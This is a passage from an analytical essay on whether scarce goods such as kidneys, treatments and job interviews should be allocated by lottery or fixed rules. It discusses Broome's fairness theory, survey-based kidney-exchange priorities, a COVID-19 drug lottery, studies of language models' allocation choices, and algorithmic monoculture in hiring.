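The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank got a score of 1, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission got 0.003. The algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants. It then picks the set of swaps with the highest total patient score from those that reach this number, so the scores never reduce the number of transplants in a round of matching.

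In simulations of five years of daily matching, about 61.7 percent of pairs got a match with or without the scores. When the scores were used, pairs with the top profile got a match nearly twice as often as pairs with the bottom one. Almost all of the change was among pairs whose blood types are hard to match.

Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using these particular scores. Their participants came from an online marketplace and had no expert advice on questions like the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission. The researchers would also want doctors, donors, patients and policy-makers to take part. Their method still shows that an institution can collect conflicting judgments, turn them into a rule that people can inspect, and test the rule's effects before it affects real patients.

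### Whether a fixed rule silences the minority

The scores imply that, given two healthy 30-year-olds, about 9 percent of people would choose the heavy drinker over the one who rarely drank. When only these two compete, the rule always selects the majority's choice. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) raises this objection to the earlier method and proposes sampling as the remedy.

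In the revised method, the survey answers determine a distribution of possible preferences. Whenever a new patient and donor enter the exchange, the algorithm draws one set of preferences from this distribution and uses it to rank the people who could receive that donor's kidney. This is close to random dictatorship, except that the preferences drawn for each donor don't belong to the donor or to any other real person.

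Freedman compared the methods by the rank that the drawn preferences gave to the patients who received kidneys, from 1 (best) to 8 (worst). The median rank over 50 simulated runs was 3.24 with sampling, 3.66 with the fixed scores and 4.06 with no priorities. All three methods matched about 62 percent of patients.

Sampling's better ranks are nearly built into the test, because the sampling method is designed to satisfy the same drawn preferences that the test uses for scoring, while the other methods don't receive them. Freedman takes the ranks as a sign that sampling satisfies the group's preferences better, but they show that the algorithm follows its own draws, not that anyone surveyed would be happier with the result.

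The objection still has some force, because the fixed rule makes almost no use of the size of each majority. When Freedman and colleagues replaced the scores with nearly equal ones in the same order, the matches hardly changed. The scores imply that only about 60 percent of people would choose a 30-year-old heavy drinker over a 70-year-old light drinker when both have had skin cancer, while more than 99 percent would choose the top profile over the bottom one. In a simple tie between two patients, the rule always picks the one with the higher-scoring profile, however large or small the majority.

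A minority can influence a fixed rule even when no individual cases are decided at random. Its members can argue for a change, which is easier when the rule is public and stable. The rule's writers could also require, say, a two-thirds majority before one profile outranks another. The 40 percent who would favour the older light drinker could then have blocked the other patient's priority. The 9 percent would still lose, but it is hard to see why a patient should go without a kidney so that this smaller minority's view can prevail in 9 percent of cases.

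## Scarce goods, lotteries and the strength of claims

The health official could afford both men's operations, so she did not have to refuse either man. Suppose instead that both need surgery this month and the hospital's operating theatre has only one free place. The place is a rival good, meaning that only one of them can have it.

The two men can now get the same result only if the theatre stays empty. A model can still choose consistently, but consistency alone doesn't give the loser a good reason for losing. If the model always picks the man whose surname comes first in the alphabet, Mr Young will lose to Mr Adams every time, for a reason that has nothing to do with his tumour. The best argument for choosing between people at random starts from this kind of case.

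### Broome's argument for lotteries

The philosopher John Broome gave the argument its best-known form in his 1990 paper "Fairness". He had already found a utilitarian approach to the question inadequate in *Selecting people randomly* (1984). Utilitarians judge acts by the total benefit they produce. If two people would benefit equally, a utilitarian has no reason to prefer tossing a coin to giving the good to either of them.

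Broome's argument depends on the idea of a claim. A reason to give someone a good is a claim if it is also a duty owed to that person. Needs, rights and debts of gratitude can create claims, but some reasons for helping a person are not claims. If one of the men runs a children's chess club, the children's interest may be a reason to operate on him, but that doesn't mean the hospital owes him the operation.

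With the help of Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, the argument can be set out as follows:

1. Fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength.
2. Nobody can divide an indivisible good in proportion to claims, so giving it to one claimant is always partly unfair to the others.
3. Giving each claimant a chance in proportion to the strength of their claim is a partial substitute.
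4. So if the good is too valuable to waste, a weighted lottery, in which stronger claims get higher chances, is fairer than simply giving the good to one claimant.

Fairness in this sense is purely comparative. Broome accepts the odd consequence that leaving the operating theatre empty would be perfectly fair to two men with equal claims, but he doesn't recommend it, because he treats fairness as one consideration among several. Claims also create a separate requirement to satisfy them, and the benefit of an operation is usually worth some unfairness. Piller notes that providing a benefit isn't always worth the unfairness, since two rival firms might both prefer that a government withhold a public resource rather than raffle it, because a raffle could help their competitor.

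People with equal claims to a good should have equal chances of getting it. Broome thinks it implausible that a person whose need is even slightly smaller than his rival's should drop from a 50 percent chance to none. *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* (Sharadin, 2016) states the resulting rule that each claimant's relative chance of winning should equal the relative strength of their claim. Claims of 0.6 and 0.4 would therefore get chances of 60 and 40 percent.

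### What a chance is worth to the loser

The man who loses the lottery goes without an operation, just as he would have if the surgeon had picked his rival directly, so one can ask what his 40 percent chance did for him. Tim Henning and Peter Stone, two critics whom Piller discusses, deny that a chance of getting a good can stand in for the good itself. They reject the view that a lottery divides an indivisible good into equal shares of probability, and Piller agrees that this view fails. Splitting the chances of an operation between two people, unlike cutting a cake in half, leaves the whole good still to be handed out, and only one of them gets it.

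Piller replies that Broome never needed that view. Broome called a chance a "surrogate satisfaction", which is ambiguous. Piller takes him to mean that the lottery partly satisfies the requirement of fairness, not the loser's claim. Giving people chances is one way of treating them, and a lottery treats equal claimants equally in that respect, although their outcomes are unequal.

A rigged toss suggests that chances are worth something, which would explain why equal chances matter. Suppose the surgeon secretly tosses a coin with two heads. The loser gets nothing, just as he would after a fair toss, but he has a complaint that the loser of a fair toss doesn't have. This difference is hard to explain if chances are worth nothing. The example answers the strong form of the objection, though it doesn't show that chances must follow the strength of claims exactly.

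### Whether the best use should prevail

Another objection is that scarce goods should go where they do the most good. Broome largely accepts this as a guide to action. In *Kamm on fairness* (1998), he considers a choice between saving one person and saving five. He argues that tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, but that one should save the five anyway because the greater good overrides fairness. In *Fairness versus doing the most good* (1994), he finds the same conflict in medical rationing.

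The philosopher Brad Hooker thinks Broome concedes too little. In his example, one person needs a medicine to save her life and another needs it to save his little finger. A weighted lottery might give the second person a one-in-a-thousand chance. Hooker sees no unfairness in giving the medicine to the first person without a lottery.

Piller finds the example distorting because the two people would gain such different benefits. He instead imagines two workers who finish a job early, so one can go home. If one did far more of the work, it would seem unfair if a lottery sent the other home. If they contributed almost equally, a weighted lottery seems a good way to decide.

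The same contrast appears in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024). Two patients need one kidney, and the strength of each patient's claim is their probability of surviving with the kidney. The probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49 in one pair, and 0.99 and 0.01 in the other. A lottery weighted by these probabilities lowers the expected chance that the recipient survives from 0.51 to 0.5002 in the close pair and from 0.99 to 0.9802 in the lopsided pair. The loss is 0.0098 both times, so someone who cares only about expected benefit has no more reason to object to one lottery than to the other.

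Yet most people would surely find the lopsided lottery worse. Piller's account of Broome suggests why. If the weaker claimant wins, the outcome neglects the stronger claim, and that is more unfair the larger the difference between them. As a rough measure (it is neither Broome's nor Piller's), let the unfairness of an outcome equal the strength of the claim that goes unmet. If the stronger claim is s and the weaker is 1 − s, giving the good to the stronger claimant has an unfairness of 1 − s. The lottery has an expected unfairness of

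s(1 − s) + (1 − s)s = 2s(1 − s),

which is 2s times as much. The lottery therefore makes the outcome 2 percent more unfair on average for the close pair and 98 percent more unfair for the lopsided one. In return it gives the weaker claimant a chance, but a patient with a claim of 0.01 was hardly owed one.

Piller concludes that Broome's theory doesn't recommend a weighted lottery when claims are very unequal. This makes the theory more plausible, but it also makes it harder to automate, because someone must decide when claims are close enough for a lottery. Broome thinks no algorithm can replace judgment about when the benefits of distributing a good justify the unfairness.

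### Two conditions and a formula

Jain and colleagues nevertheless turn the theory into something an algorithm can follow. They take two conditions from Broome:

- People with stronger claims should have a greater chance of getting the good.
- Stronger claims should not completely override weaker ones.

An algorithm that always picks the strongest claims violates the second condition because it gives everyone else no chance. It also violates the first, because someone whose claim was almost strong enough has the same zero chance as someone with hardly any claim. A lottery that gives everyone an equal chance violates the first condition whenever claims differ in strength.

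Their weighted selection meets both conditions by filling the places one at a time. If person i has a claim of strength c_i, between 0 and 1, the chance of being picked in round t is

w_i,t = c_i / C_t,

where C_t is the sum of the claims of everyone still waiting. Suppose three patients with claims of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 compete for two places. Their chances in the first round are 50, 33 and 17 percent. If the first patient wins, the other two have chances of 67 and 33 percent in the second round. Over both rounds, the three patients' chances of getting a place are 85, 73 and 42 percent.

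The first patient's claim is three times as strong as the third's, but his overall chance is only about twice as high, so the formula isn't strictly proportional when there are several places. Broome probably wouldn't mind, since he says he doesn't mean "proportion" to be taken too precisely.

For cases like Hooker's, Jain and colleagues propose a partial lottery. The institution gives some places to those with the strongest claims and runs the weighted lottery among those nearest the cut-off. In one version, half the places go to the strongest claimants and the lottery fills the other half, with two entrants for each place. This avoids giving a kidney to a patient with almost no prospect of survival. It also replaces one sharp line with two smaller ones, since claimants just above the lottery group are certain of a place, those in the group have about an even chance, and those just below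 it have none.

The argument covers only goods that people compete for. Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice because a court should judge each defendant separately, not by comparison with others. The same reasoning excludes the health official's original decision, since the two men were not competing.

### A lottery for a COVID-19 drug

Hospitals have used weighted lotteries to allocate real treatments. In December 2021, Pennsylvania's health department told UPMC, a large health system, to expect 450 doses of an antibody drug that protected people with weak immune systems from COVID-19. On a broad definition, more than 200,000 of UPMC's patients might have been eligible. *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* (McCreary, Essien and colleagues, 2023) describes how a committee decided who would get the doses.

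The committee rejected first-come, first-served and letting doctors refer their own patients, because it thought that neither would give everyone a meaningful opportunity and that both would probably widen existing health disparities. Instead, it restricted the first lottery to the 10,834 patients with the most severe immune problems and entered all of them automatically. *Transparency, health equity, and strategies in state-based protocols for remdesivir allocation* reports that some US states used requests or first-come, first-served to distribute remdesivir, a scarce antiviral drug, to hospitals.

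The 1,800 patients who lived in disadvantaged neighbourhoods got two entries each, and the others got one. This works like the formula above with claims of 1 and 2. Patients with one entry had about a 3.6 percent chance of winning, and those with two had about a 7 percent chance. In the draw, 3.5 percent of those with one entry and 7.3 percent of those with two won. A team that could not see the patients' identities ran the draw with an online random number generator while two of its members checked the procedure.

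Claims in Broome's sense only partly explain the extra entry. One reason for it was that people in crowded housing faced a higher risk of infection, which seems to strengthen their claim to protection. But the committee also wanted to benefit the community, partly by reducing transmission, which helps other people. Broome's wider moral theory allows an institution to consider such benefits, though the odds then reflect those benefits as well as fairness.

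Only 125 of the 450 winners received the drug. Another 181 declined it, 86 didn't answer repeated calls, 46 turned out to be ineligible, and 12 accepted at first but never had the injection. Black patients made up 7.1 percent of the pool and 9.1 percent of the winners, but only 3 of the 41 Black winners received the drug, compared with 118 of 402 White winners. The lottery determined who was offered the drug, but whether winners received it depended on things like working phone numbers, the cost of the injection and trust in a new drug.

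### When claims are uncertain

UPMC could look up a patient's diagnosis and address, but many claims depend on predictions. Jain and colleagues argue that the uncertainty in such predictions strengthens the case for randomizing. An institution usually estimates a person's claim from what happened to people with similar records. The records may leave out what matters or include few people like the applicant, and two equally accurate models may rank that applicant differently. An institution that always chooses the people with the highest predictions treats small differences between estimates as real differences between people.

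They tested this on Swiss unemployment records from 2003. They assumed that job-search help and training should go to people who would otherwise stay unemployed for at least a year. Among those who had received no help, 44 percent did. Each model selected the quarter of people with the highest predicted risk. On average across three types of model, only 63.3 percent of those selected stayed unemployed for a year or more.

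Randomizing had little effect by comparison. Giving half the places to those with the highest predictions and raffling the other half among those around the cut-off lowered the share of places that went to the target group by only 0.8 percentage points.

Another method used disagreement between models to set the odds. Jain and colleagues trained 11 versions of each model, each on half of the training data. Anyone whom all 11 versions ranked in the top quarter got a place. A weighted lottery among the others filled the remaining places, with each person's weight equal to the share of versions that had ranked them in the top quarter. For random forests, which combine many simple models, this method raffled 32 percent of the places and lost 0.2 points, while raffling the same number of places around the cut-off lost 0.6 points. Single decision trees disagreed far more, so the method raffled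 74 percent of the places and lost 1.4 points, compared with 4.0 for raffling the same number around the cut-off.

These results show that a lottery can involve little loss, but they don't show that uncertainty alone makes one fair. If the best estimates of two claims are 0.6 and 0.4, and errors in either direction are equally likely, the first claimant still probably has the stronger claim. If there is time, collecting better evidence would help more than a draw. Supporters of lotteries can reply that some errors will remain however much evidence the institution collects, and that a fixed rule commits it to making them at the expense of the same people.

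Some philosophers reject Broome's theory because nobody can calculate how strong claims are. Jain and colleagues answer that every method of allocation, including a utilitarian one, needs similar estimates. That seems right, but it doesn't justify a lottery whose weights come from bad estimates. If a model consistently underrates the claims of disabled people, a weighted lottery will give them some chance, but a lower one than they are owed.

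### Why matching the spread is not a fair lottery

Spread-matching also chooses at random, so it is easy to confuse with a lottery of this kind. Suppose two patients need the same kidney, the strengths of their claims are 0.6 and 0.4, and 90 percent of the public would choose the first patient.

| Procedure | First patient's chance | Second patient's chance | What sets the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
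| Top-claim selection | 100% | 0% | Whose claim is stronger |
| Weighted lottery | 60% | 40% | How strong each claim is |
| Spread-matching | 90% | 10% | How many people prefer each patient |

The 90 percent is the share of people who favour the first patient, not a measure of how much stronger his claim is. If the claims had strengths of 0.51 and 0.49 and everyone noticed the difference, they might all choose the first patient. Spread-matching would then give the second patient no chance, although the claims were almost equal.

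Better public information can make the second patient worse off. Suppose each person judges the gap between the claims correctly on average, but with normally distributed random errors. If 90 percent of people choose the first patient when the gap is 0.2, the errors have a standard deviation of about 0.16. If better information halved that standard deviation, about 99.5 percent would choose the first patient. Under spread-matching, the second patient's chance would fall from 10 percent to about 0.5 percent, even though his claim had not changed.

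Opinion can also depend on traits that give nobody a claim, such as marital status. When two patients compete, whatever makes one more popular lowers the other's chance. Jain and colleagues reject natural human inconsistency as a substitute for a deliberate lottery for similar reasons. Human inconsistency is not guaranteed to distribute outcomes according to claims, and social biases often concentrate the bad outcomes on marginalised groups.

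Their two conditions would not reveal the problem in the table, because 90 percent is more than 10 percent and 10 percent is more than zero. Spread-matching violates the conditions only when most people prefer the weaker claimant, when they split evenly between claimants with unequal claims, or when they all agree. Ruling out the 90-10 odds requires that chances be at least roughly proportional to claims.

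The two procedures can use the same formula. Freedman and colleagues fitted the weighted-lottery formula to their kidney-exchange survey, with popularity scores in place of claims. Those scores may describe fairly well how people choose. But if they measured claims, a hospital would owe the lowest-scoring patient about a three-hundredth of what it owed the highest-scoring one, and people can choose the higher-scoring patient every time without believing that.

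Rivalry also creates a practical problem when a model considers each file separately. If it has a 55 percent chance of approving each of two men, it will approve both 30 percent of the time and neither 20 percent of the time. With one theatre place, only about half of the runs produce a decision the hospital can carry out. A lottery avoids this by making one draw among all the claimants.

Public judgments could still help set the weights in a lottery. An institution could ask people how strong each patient's claim is, instead of who should win, and average the answers. If the averages were 0.6 and 0.4, the first patient would get a 60 percent chance, even if 90 percent of respondents rated his claim higher. Spread-matching would give him a 90 percent chance, the same as letting a randomly chosen respondent decide.

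### How people and models allocate a kidney

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, put choices of this kind to language models and compared their answers with people's answers in earlier studies. In the main experiment, 14 scenarios each described two patients by age, how much they drank before diagnosis and how many dependants they had. Nine pairs differed in only one respect, and five required a trade-off. Each model went through all 14 scenarios 60 times.

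Averaged over the scenarios, 17.31 percent of human answers went to the patient most people did not choose. The corresponding figures for the models ranged from 0.24 percent for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.19 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The low figures show that the models repeated themselves, not that they agreed with people. The individual answers in the paper's appendix reproduce most of the models' figures only if "majority" means each model's own usual choice. Claude usually favoured patients with fewer dependants, while most people favoured those with more. In the three scenarios where only the number of dependants differed, it did so 65, 82 and 92 percent of the time. At least 17 percent of its answers overall therefore went against the human majority. (GPT-4o's reported figure of 2.98 percent doesn't fit its individual answers, which imply about 0.1 percent.)

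Some of the models' preferences also depended on which patient the researchers described first. Reversing the order changed Claude's preference in 36 percent of scenarios and GPT-4o's in 7 percent. A model can therefore give nearly the same answer every time for an irrelevant reason, such as the order of the descriptions.

Dickerson and colleagues treat the gap between 17.31 percent and the models' figures as a failure to represent human disagreement. That is a reasonable criticism of a model used to study moral opinion, but it doesn't follow that the less popular patient should get the kidney 17.31 percent of the time. One scenario compares two 32-year-olds who differ only in that one had a daily drink before diagnosis. Their claims look almost equal, so a fair lottery would give each a chance near 50 percent. When a patient has children, their needs are a good reason to save her, but if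 the duty is owed to the children, those needs don't strengthen her own claim.

The researchers also repeated the experiment with a coin flip as a third option. People chose it in every kind of scenario, while most models hardly ever did. Claude chose it more often than the other models but still much less often than people. Other wordings, such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information", somewhat changed the choices of a few models, but indecision remained rare.

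A person who chooses the coin is recommending equal chances. Without that option, a forced-choice question can't distinguish people who favour equal chances from people who disagree about which patient should win and aren't recommending a lottery at all. Suppose everyone surveyed thinks two patients have equal claims but has to name one, and 80 percent name the patient at the top of the page. A model that matches the spread of human answers would give that patient an 80 percent chance, even though everyone surveyed thought the chance should be 50 percent.

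Further training made models choose more like people, up to a point. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller open models on the choices of 132 people, using 30 decisions from each person and keeping ten more for testing. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, predicted 77 percent of the choices after training, up from 58 percent. When a coin flip was also an option, its accuracy rose from 45 to 66 percent. A simple decision tree trained on the same choices scored 78 percent without the coin and 64 percent with it. None of the models had flipped a coin before the training, and afterwards they often did. But more than 60 percent of their flips came where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75 percent of the cases where the person had chosen the coin.

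The models in the main experiments, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2024 and 2025, and current models may respond differently when offered a coin flip. Without that option, their choices have probably not become much more varied, since GPT-5.6 Sol rarely changed its answers to clinical dilemmas.

Dickerson and colleagues recommend that systems for ethically sensitive decisions show several plausible recommendations along with how often each should occur. That is closer to reporting a split than to picking one option at random. A hospital with one kidney could use it to learn what people think, but would still have to decide how strong each patient's claim was. If the claims were close, the hospital could hold the lottery with an ordinary random number generator, as UPMC did.

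## Stakes, finality and repeated chances

A hospital with one kidney and two patients who have nearly equal claims to it can reasonably draw lots, even though the patient who loses may die. This is hard to reconcile with the common view that important decisions should be consistent and that only trivial ones should be left to chance.

### What high stakes change

Mistakes do more harm when the stakes are higher. In the earlier example of 1,000 undecided men, drawing each answer from the 55-45 split gave about 45 more of them the wrong treatment than always giving the majority answer. If each mistake had only wasted a £50 bicycle grant, the extra mistakes would have cost £2,250.

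When two patients have equal claims to one kidney, however, drawing lots adds no mistakes, no matter how high the stakes. This is because higher stakes only add weight to existing reasons for choosing one option over another and don't create new ones.

Higher stakes also increase the demand for justification. A council can perhaps get away with not explaining why someone's neighbour got a bicycle grant and he didn't, but a health service can't do that with an operation. This counts against an unexplained draw but not against every lottery, because a hospital can explain that two claims were too close to separate. That is a better explanation than it could give for following alphabetical order.

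High stakes make it worth spending more to find out whether one option is better. A £200 specialist opinion is worth paying for if it shows which of two patients needs surgery sooner. It makes little sense for a council to spend £60 of staff time choosing between two applicants for a £50 grant, and it might as well toss a coin. So there is a case for drawing lots when very little is at stake, and also when a great deal is at stake but no more evidence can be found to settle the choice.

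Institutions have used lotteries to allocate goods when the stakes were high. Besides the COVID-19 drug, Jain and colleagues mention places at medical schools and some public schools. But they exclude criminal justice, where the stakes are just as high, because defendants don't compete for an acquittal. The stakes alone are therefore little help in deciding whether to use a lottery. It also matters whether people are competing for the same good and how nearly equal their claims are.

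### One decision or a hundred

Finality matters partly because luck evens out over many decisions. If a person faces n independent decisions, each with a chance p of success, the standard deviation of the share that succeed is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

| Number of decisions, at p = 0.5 | Standard deviation of a person's success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.25 |
| 25 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.05 |

Suppose a delivery app offers each job at random to one of two equally well-placed couriers. Over 100 jobs, each courier has about a 96 percent chance of getting between 40 and 60 of them. But the tumour patient faces only one decision, so if he is refused the operation, no later draw makes up for it.

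The formula assumes that the decisions are independent. If any two decisions about the same person have a correlation r, the standard deviation becomes

√(p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)r)/n).

With r = 0.2 and p = 0.5, the standard deviation is about 0.23 after a hundred decisions, roughly what it would be after five independent ones. Further decisions hardly reduce it, because it never falls below 0.22.

An early success can make later ones more likely, so decisions become correlated. Jain and colleagues call this patterned inequality. For example, a hospital that gives scarce treatment to patients with the longest life expectancy favours people whom earlier treatment kept healthy. Jain and colleagues argue that a weighted lottery at each stage would leave fewer people with nothing than always choosing the strongest claim would, provided that many people start with similar claims and each success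 strengthens the winner's next claim enough. That seems plausible, but the first lottery would still have lasting effects.

The fact that luck evens out over repeated decisions is a weak reason to draw lots. It makes random decisions easier to tolerate, but taking turns divides outcomes more evenly whenever one decider can keep a record. If the app alternated between the two couriers, each would get exactly 50 jobs.

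Finality does not rule out a lottery. A kidney transplant is final however the hospital chooses the patient. But a final draw cannot be defended on the grounds that today's loser will probably win next time, so it needs some other justification, such as equal claims.

### Trying again

If an applicant can resubmit the same file at no cost and the office makes a new draw each time, persistence pays. The chance of at least one success in n tries is

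1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At p = 0.3, one try succeeds 30 percent of the time, two tries 51 percent and three tries 65.7 percent.

Suppose half the applicants try once and the other half try up to three times, all with identical files. If each try has a 30 percent chance of approval, the office approves about 48 percent of applicants instead of the 30 percent it intended. To return to 30 percent overall, it would have to cut the chance on each try to about 17 percent. Persistent applicants would then have about a 43 percent chance of approval, while those who try once would have 17 percent instead of 30.

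With a consistent decider, a second application helps only if something has changed, such as a new scan. That gives applicants a reason to improve their evidence instead of submitting the same application again.

Storing the first result also prevents unlimited retries. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, from the hiring-software company pymetrics. Job applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks. If they applied for another job through the company within 330 days, it reused their results. Nobody could keep playing until they got a good score, but one bad score could count against an applicant with several employers for nearly eleven months. Storing a result prevents abuse by making a decision more final, so an institution that does this needs a way to correct mistakes.

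### Appeals

An appeal is supposed to correct wrong decisions, but a second random draw can't do that reliably. Suppose an office has refused 100 people, 40 of whom it should have approved. If the appeal is a new draw with a 30 percent chance of success, it approves about 12 of those 40 but also about 18 of the 60 who were rightly refused, which raises the number of wrong results from 40 to about 46. A reviewer who reads the files and judges 80 percent of them correctly would leave about 20 wrong results.

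After a lottery between people with equal claims, there may be no wrong result to correct, but an appeal can still check whether the file was accurate and the draw honest. Suppose a service draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each applicant and approves him if the number is below his chance of approval. One man's number was 0.58 and his chance was 0.55, so the service refused him. But his file gave the wrong age, and his chance should have been 0.60. If the service kept his number, it can compare it with the corrected chance and approve him. A new draw would make him risk losing again because of the service's mistake.

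### When every employer refuses the same person

A refusal is less final when somebody else can say yes. Even a reader who thinks that one employer's arbitrary refusal wrongs nobody may therefore object when every employer refuses the same applicant. The systemic exclusion rate measures how common this is. Jain and colleagues, who credit it to work by Rishi Bommasani, Kathleen Creel and others in 2022, define it for m deciders as

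the average over all people i of (1 − o_i1) × (1 − o_i2) × … × (1 − o_im),

where o_ij is 1 if decider j says yes to person i and 0 otherwise. The product is 1 only for someone whom all m deciders refuse, so the average is the share of people who get nothing from anyone.

Suppose five employers each interview 25 percent of the same applicants.

| How the employers choose | Applicants with no interview | Interviews per applicant who gets any |
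|---|---|---|
| One shared, fixed ranking | 75% | 5 |
| Independent draws with equal chances | 23.7% | 1.6 |
| Independent draws with a 45% chance for half the applicants and 5% for the rest | 41.2% | 2.1 |

The second figure is 0.75⁵. The third row is closer to what spread-matching would do if most people preferred one kind of applicant. In that row, 5 percent of the favoured half would get no interview, compared with 77 percent of the other half. Independent draws therefore protect people against bad luck with one employer, but they do little for someone the reference population dislikes.

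### How much models agree

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that using different models does less than one would expect to keep employers from sharing a ranking. On one set of multiple-choice questions given to 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed among the three wrong options. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

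Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers each picked a quarter of the applicants at random, 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent got none. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of those people may have been plainly unsuited to the job. The models included GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, which are now old.

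Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested models from ten developers, all released in 2025 or later. Each model read a job vacancy and two candidates' profiles and chose one candidate to call back. The researchers varied one candidate's apparent race, sex and age, and repeated every choice 20 times. They counted that candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time. By this measure, the exclusion rate was 5.6 percent before the later training that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant, and 17.3 percent after it. (If every model had favoured one candidate by an independent coin toss, the rate would have been about 1 percent.)

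Most of the increase seems to come from the models agreeing more about qualifications, which an employer would want from better models. Demographic bias accounts for the differences between groups. After the later training, the rate was 20.1 percent for older candidates and 14.5 percent for younger ones.

Bone and colleagues measured how far the models' usual preferences coincide, which isn't quite the share of people whom every model would refuse. A candidate counts as excluded if each of the ten models chooses him 45 percent of the time. But if each model made one independent choice with those odds, he would get at least one callback 99.7 percent of the time. Their figures therefore can't show how much exclusion random variation would prevent.

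Real applications provide a check on these simulations. Bommasani and colleagues obtained pymetrics' records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The company trained its models on the game results of people who already worked in the roles, and one model could serve several jobs. On average, the models declined to recommend 41.8 percent of applications. Among people who applied for four jobs, 10 percent got no recommendation at all. Four independent refusals at the average rate would give about 3 percent. Among those who applied for ten, 4 percent got none, compared with about 0.02 percent on the same rough calculation. (The researchers' own baseline uses each job's refusal rate, and the actual rate was above it for every number of applications.)

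Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American companies. The exclusion rate in that experiment was close to what independent decisions would produce. The contrast is only suggestive, because the economists designed the fictional applicants to be about equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability. Independent employers who all noticed the same weakness would reject the same people. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of applicants' quality, so they can't say how much of the excess exclusion reflects good judgment.

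The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models, and every applicant was recommended by at least 52. But nobody applies for every job. When they sampled from jobs linked to the ones people had applied for, it took 25 applications to bring the exclusion rate below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. A recommendation also only gets an applicant as far as a human recruiter.

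### Losing interviews and losing jobs

Suppose the five employers in the example have one job each and there are 100 applicants. A shared ranking leaves 75 people without an interview and independent draws leave about 24, but 95 people end up without a job either way. As long as the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm changes who is unemployed but not how many people are. This point is central to Hedden and Raghavan's defence of shared algorithms in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026). If the first employer hires the top candidate, the second hires the runner-up, so rejection by one employer doesn't mean rejection by all.

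They accept that an interview can be useful practice and that some people may value human consideration for its own sake. But they doubt that getting past the first screen is worth much to someone who never hears about it and doesn't get the job.

Kim and colleagues found support for this view when they simulated hiring instead of interviews, with 60 applicants and 30 employers who had one job each. Among applicants who found work, the average applicant got a job they liked better when every employer used the same model, because the best candidates had offers from everyone and could choose. Applying widely raises the same problem as resubmission, since each new employer is another try, and a shared model reduced its advantage. Someone who sent 30 applications was about twice as likely to find work as someone who sent one, compared with about seven times as likely when employers chose at random.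 Hedden and Raghavan note that people who can send more applications tend to be wealthier, though the unemployed may have more time to apply.

The argument about numbers works only when places are limited. If five lenders each approve 25 percent of the same applicants and have enough money for everyone they approve, 25 people in 100 get loans under a shared ranking and 76 do under independent draws. Hedden and Raghavan dismiss the equivalent case in hiring because it would require extra jobs. Their objection is fair for jobs, but much weaker for goods that one person can use without leaving less for others.

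Their reply about fairness is harder to answer. Suppose two candidates' claims would justify chances of 90 and 10 percent. A fixed rule that gives them 100 and 0 is closer to those chances than a coin toss is, with a total variation distance of 0.1 rather than 0.4. So even someone who accepts weighted lotteries has no reason to prefer a lottery with arbitrary odds to a fixed ranking.

Another worry is that a shared algorithm would leave the same people without work year after year. Hedden and Raghavan respond that a decent algorithm accounts for new qualifications and recent performance, and that separate algorithms can also produce a permanent loser. Suppose one employer ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. They hire A and C. If both rankings reverse the next year, they hire C and A, and B is out of work again. The example is sound, but Hedden and Raghavan assume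 that whatever lowers a candidate's rank can improve. Candidates can't change their age, and the bias that Bone and colleagues found most consistently was against older candidates.

### Draws by one decider or differences between deciders

Variation can come from a random draw by each employer or from employers judging people differently. Differences in judgment can carry information that a random number can't. Hedden and Raghavan describe a 2021 model by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan in which two employers each hire one person. Each employer has its own imperfect way of ranking candidates and can switch to a shared one that is slightly more accurate. Under some conditions, each does better by switching, whatever the other does, but when both switch, they hire worse people overall than if neither had. Two separate assessments together contain more information than one shared assessment,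 even if each is less accurate.

Hedden and Raghavan think the loss is usually modest, partly because separate assessors tend to make similar mistakes anyway. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, employers with separate assessments hired better people than employers who shared a single one. Averaging all the assessments into one ranking gave the best results, but every employer would then use that ranking, so the people at the bottom of it would get no interviews.

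Differences between deciders have other advantages. Each employer can treat the same file the same way every time and explain its decision, and a rejected applicant can look for an employer that values different things. But buying models from ten companies doesn't guarantee such differences. The models may rank applicants similarly, and any prejudice the companies share will affect all the rankings.

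A deliberate lottery can reduce systemic exclusion even when everyone uses the same model. Jain and colleagues simulated employers who each used the partial lottery, raffling half their places among candidates near the cut-off. With more than two employers, this lowered the systemic exclusion rate by over 20 percent and expected benefit by about 2 percent. The simulated employers had almost identical estimates of each candidate, which is when there is the most exclusion for a lottery to remove.

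Each employer that uses a lottery should store one draw per applicant, so that applicants get a new chance only by applying elsewhere. Each employer's draw must also be independent of the others. If a software company assigned each applicant one random number for all its clients to use, an applicant with a bad number would be rejected by every client. With five clients each interviewing a quarter of applicants, the exclusion rate would again be 75 percent.

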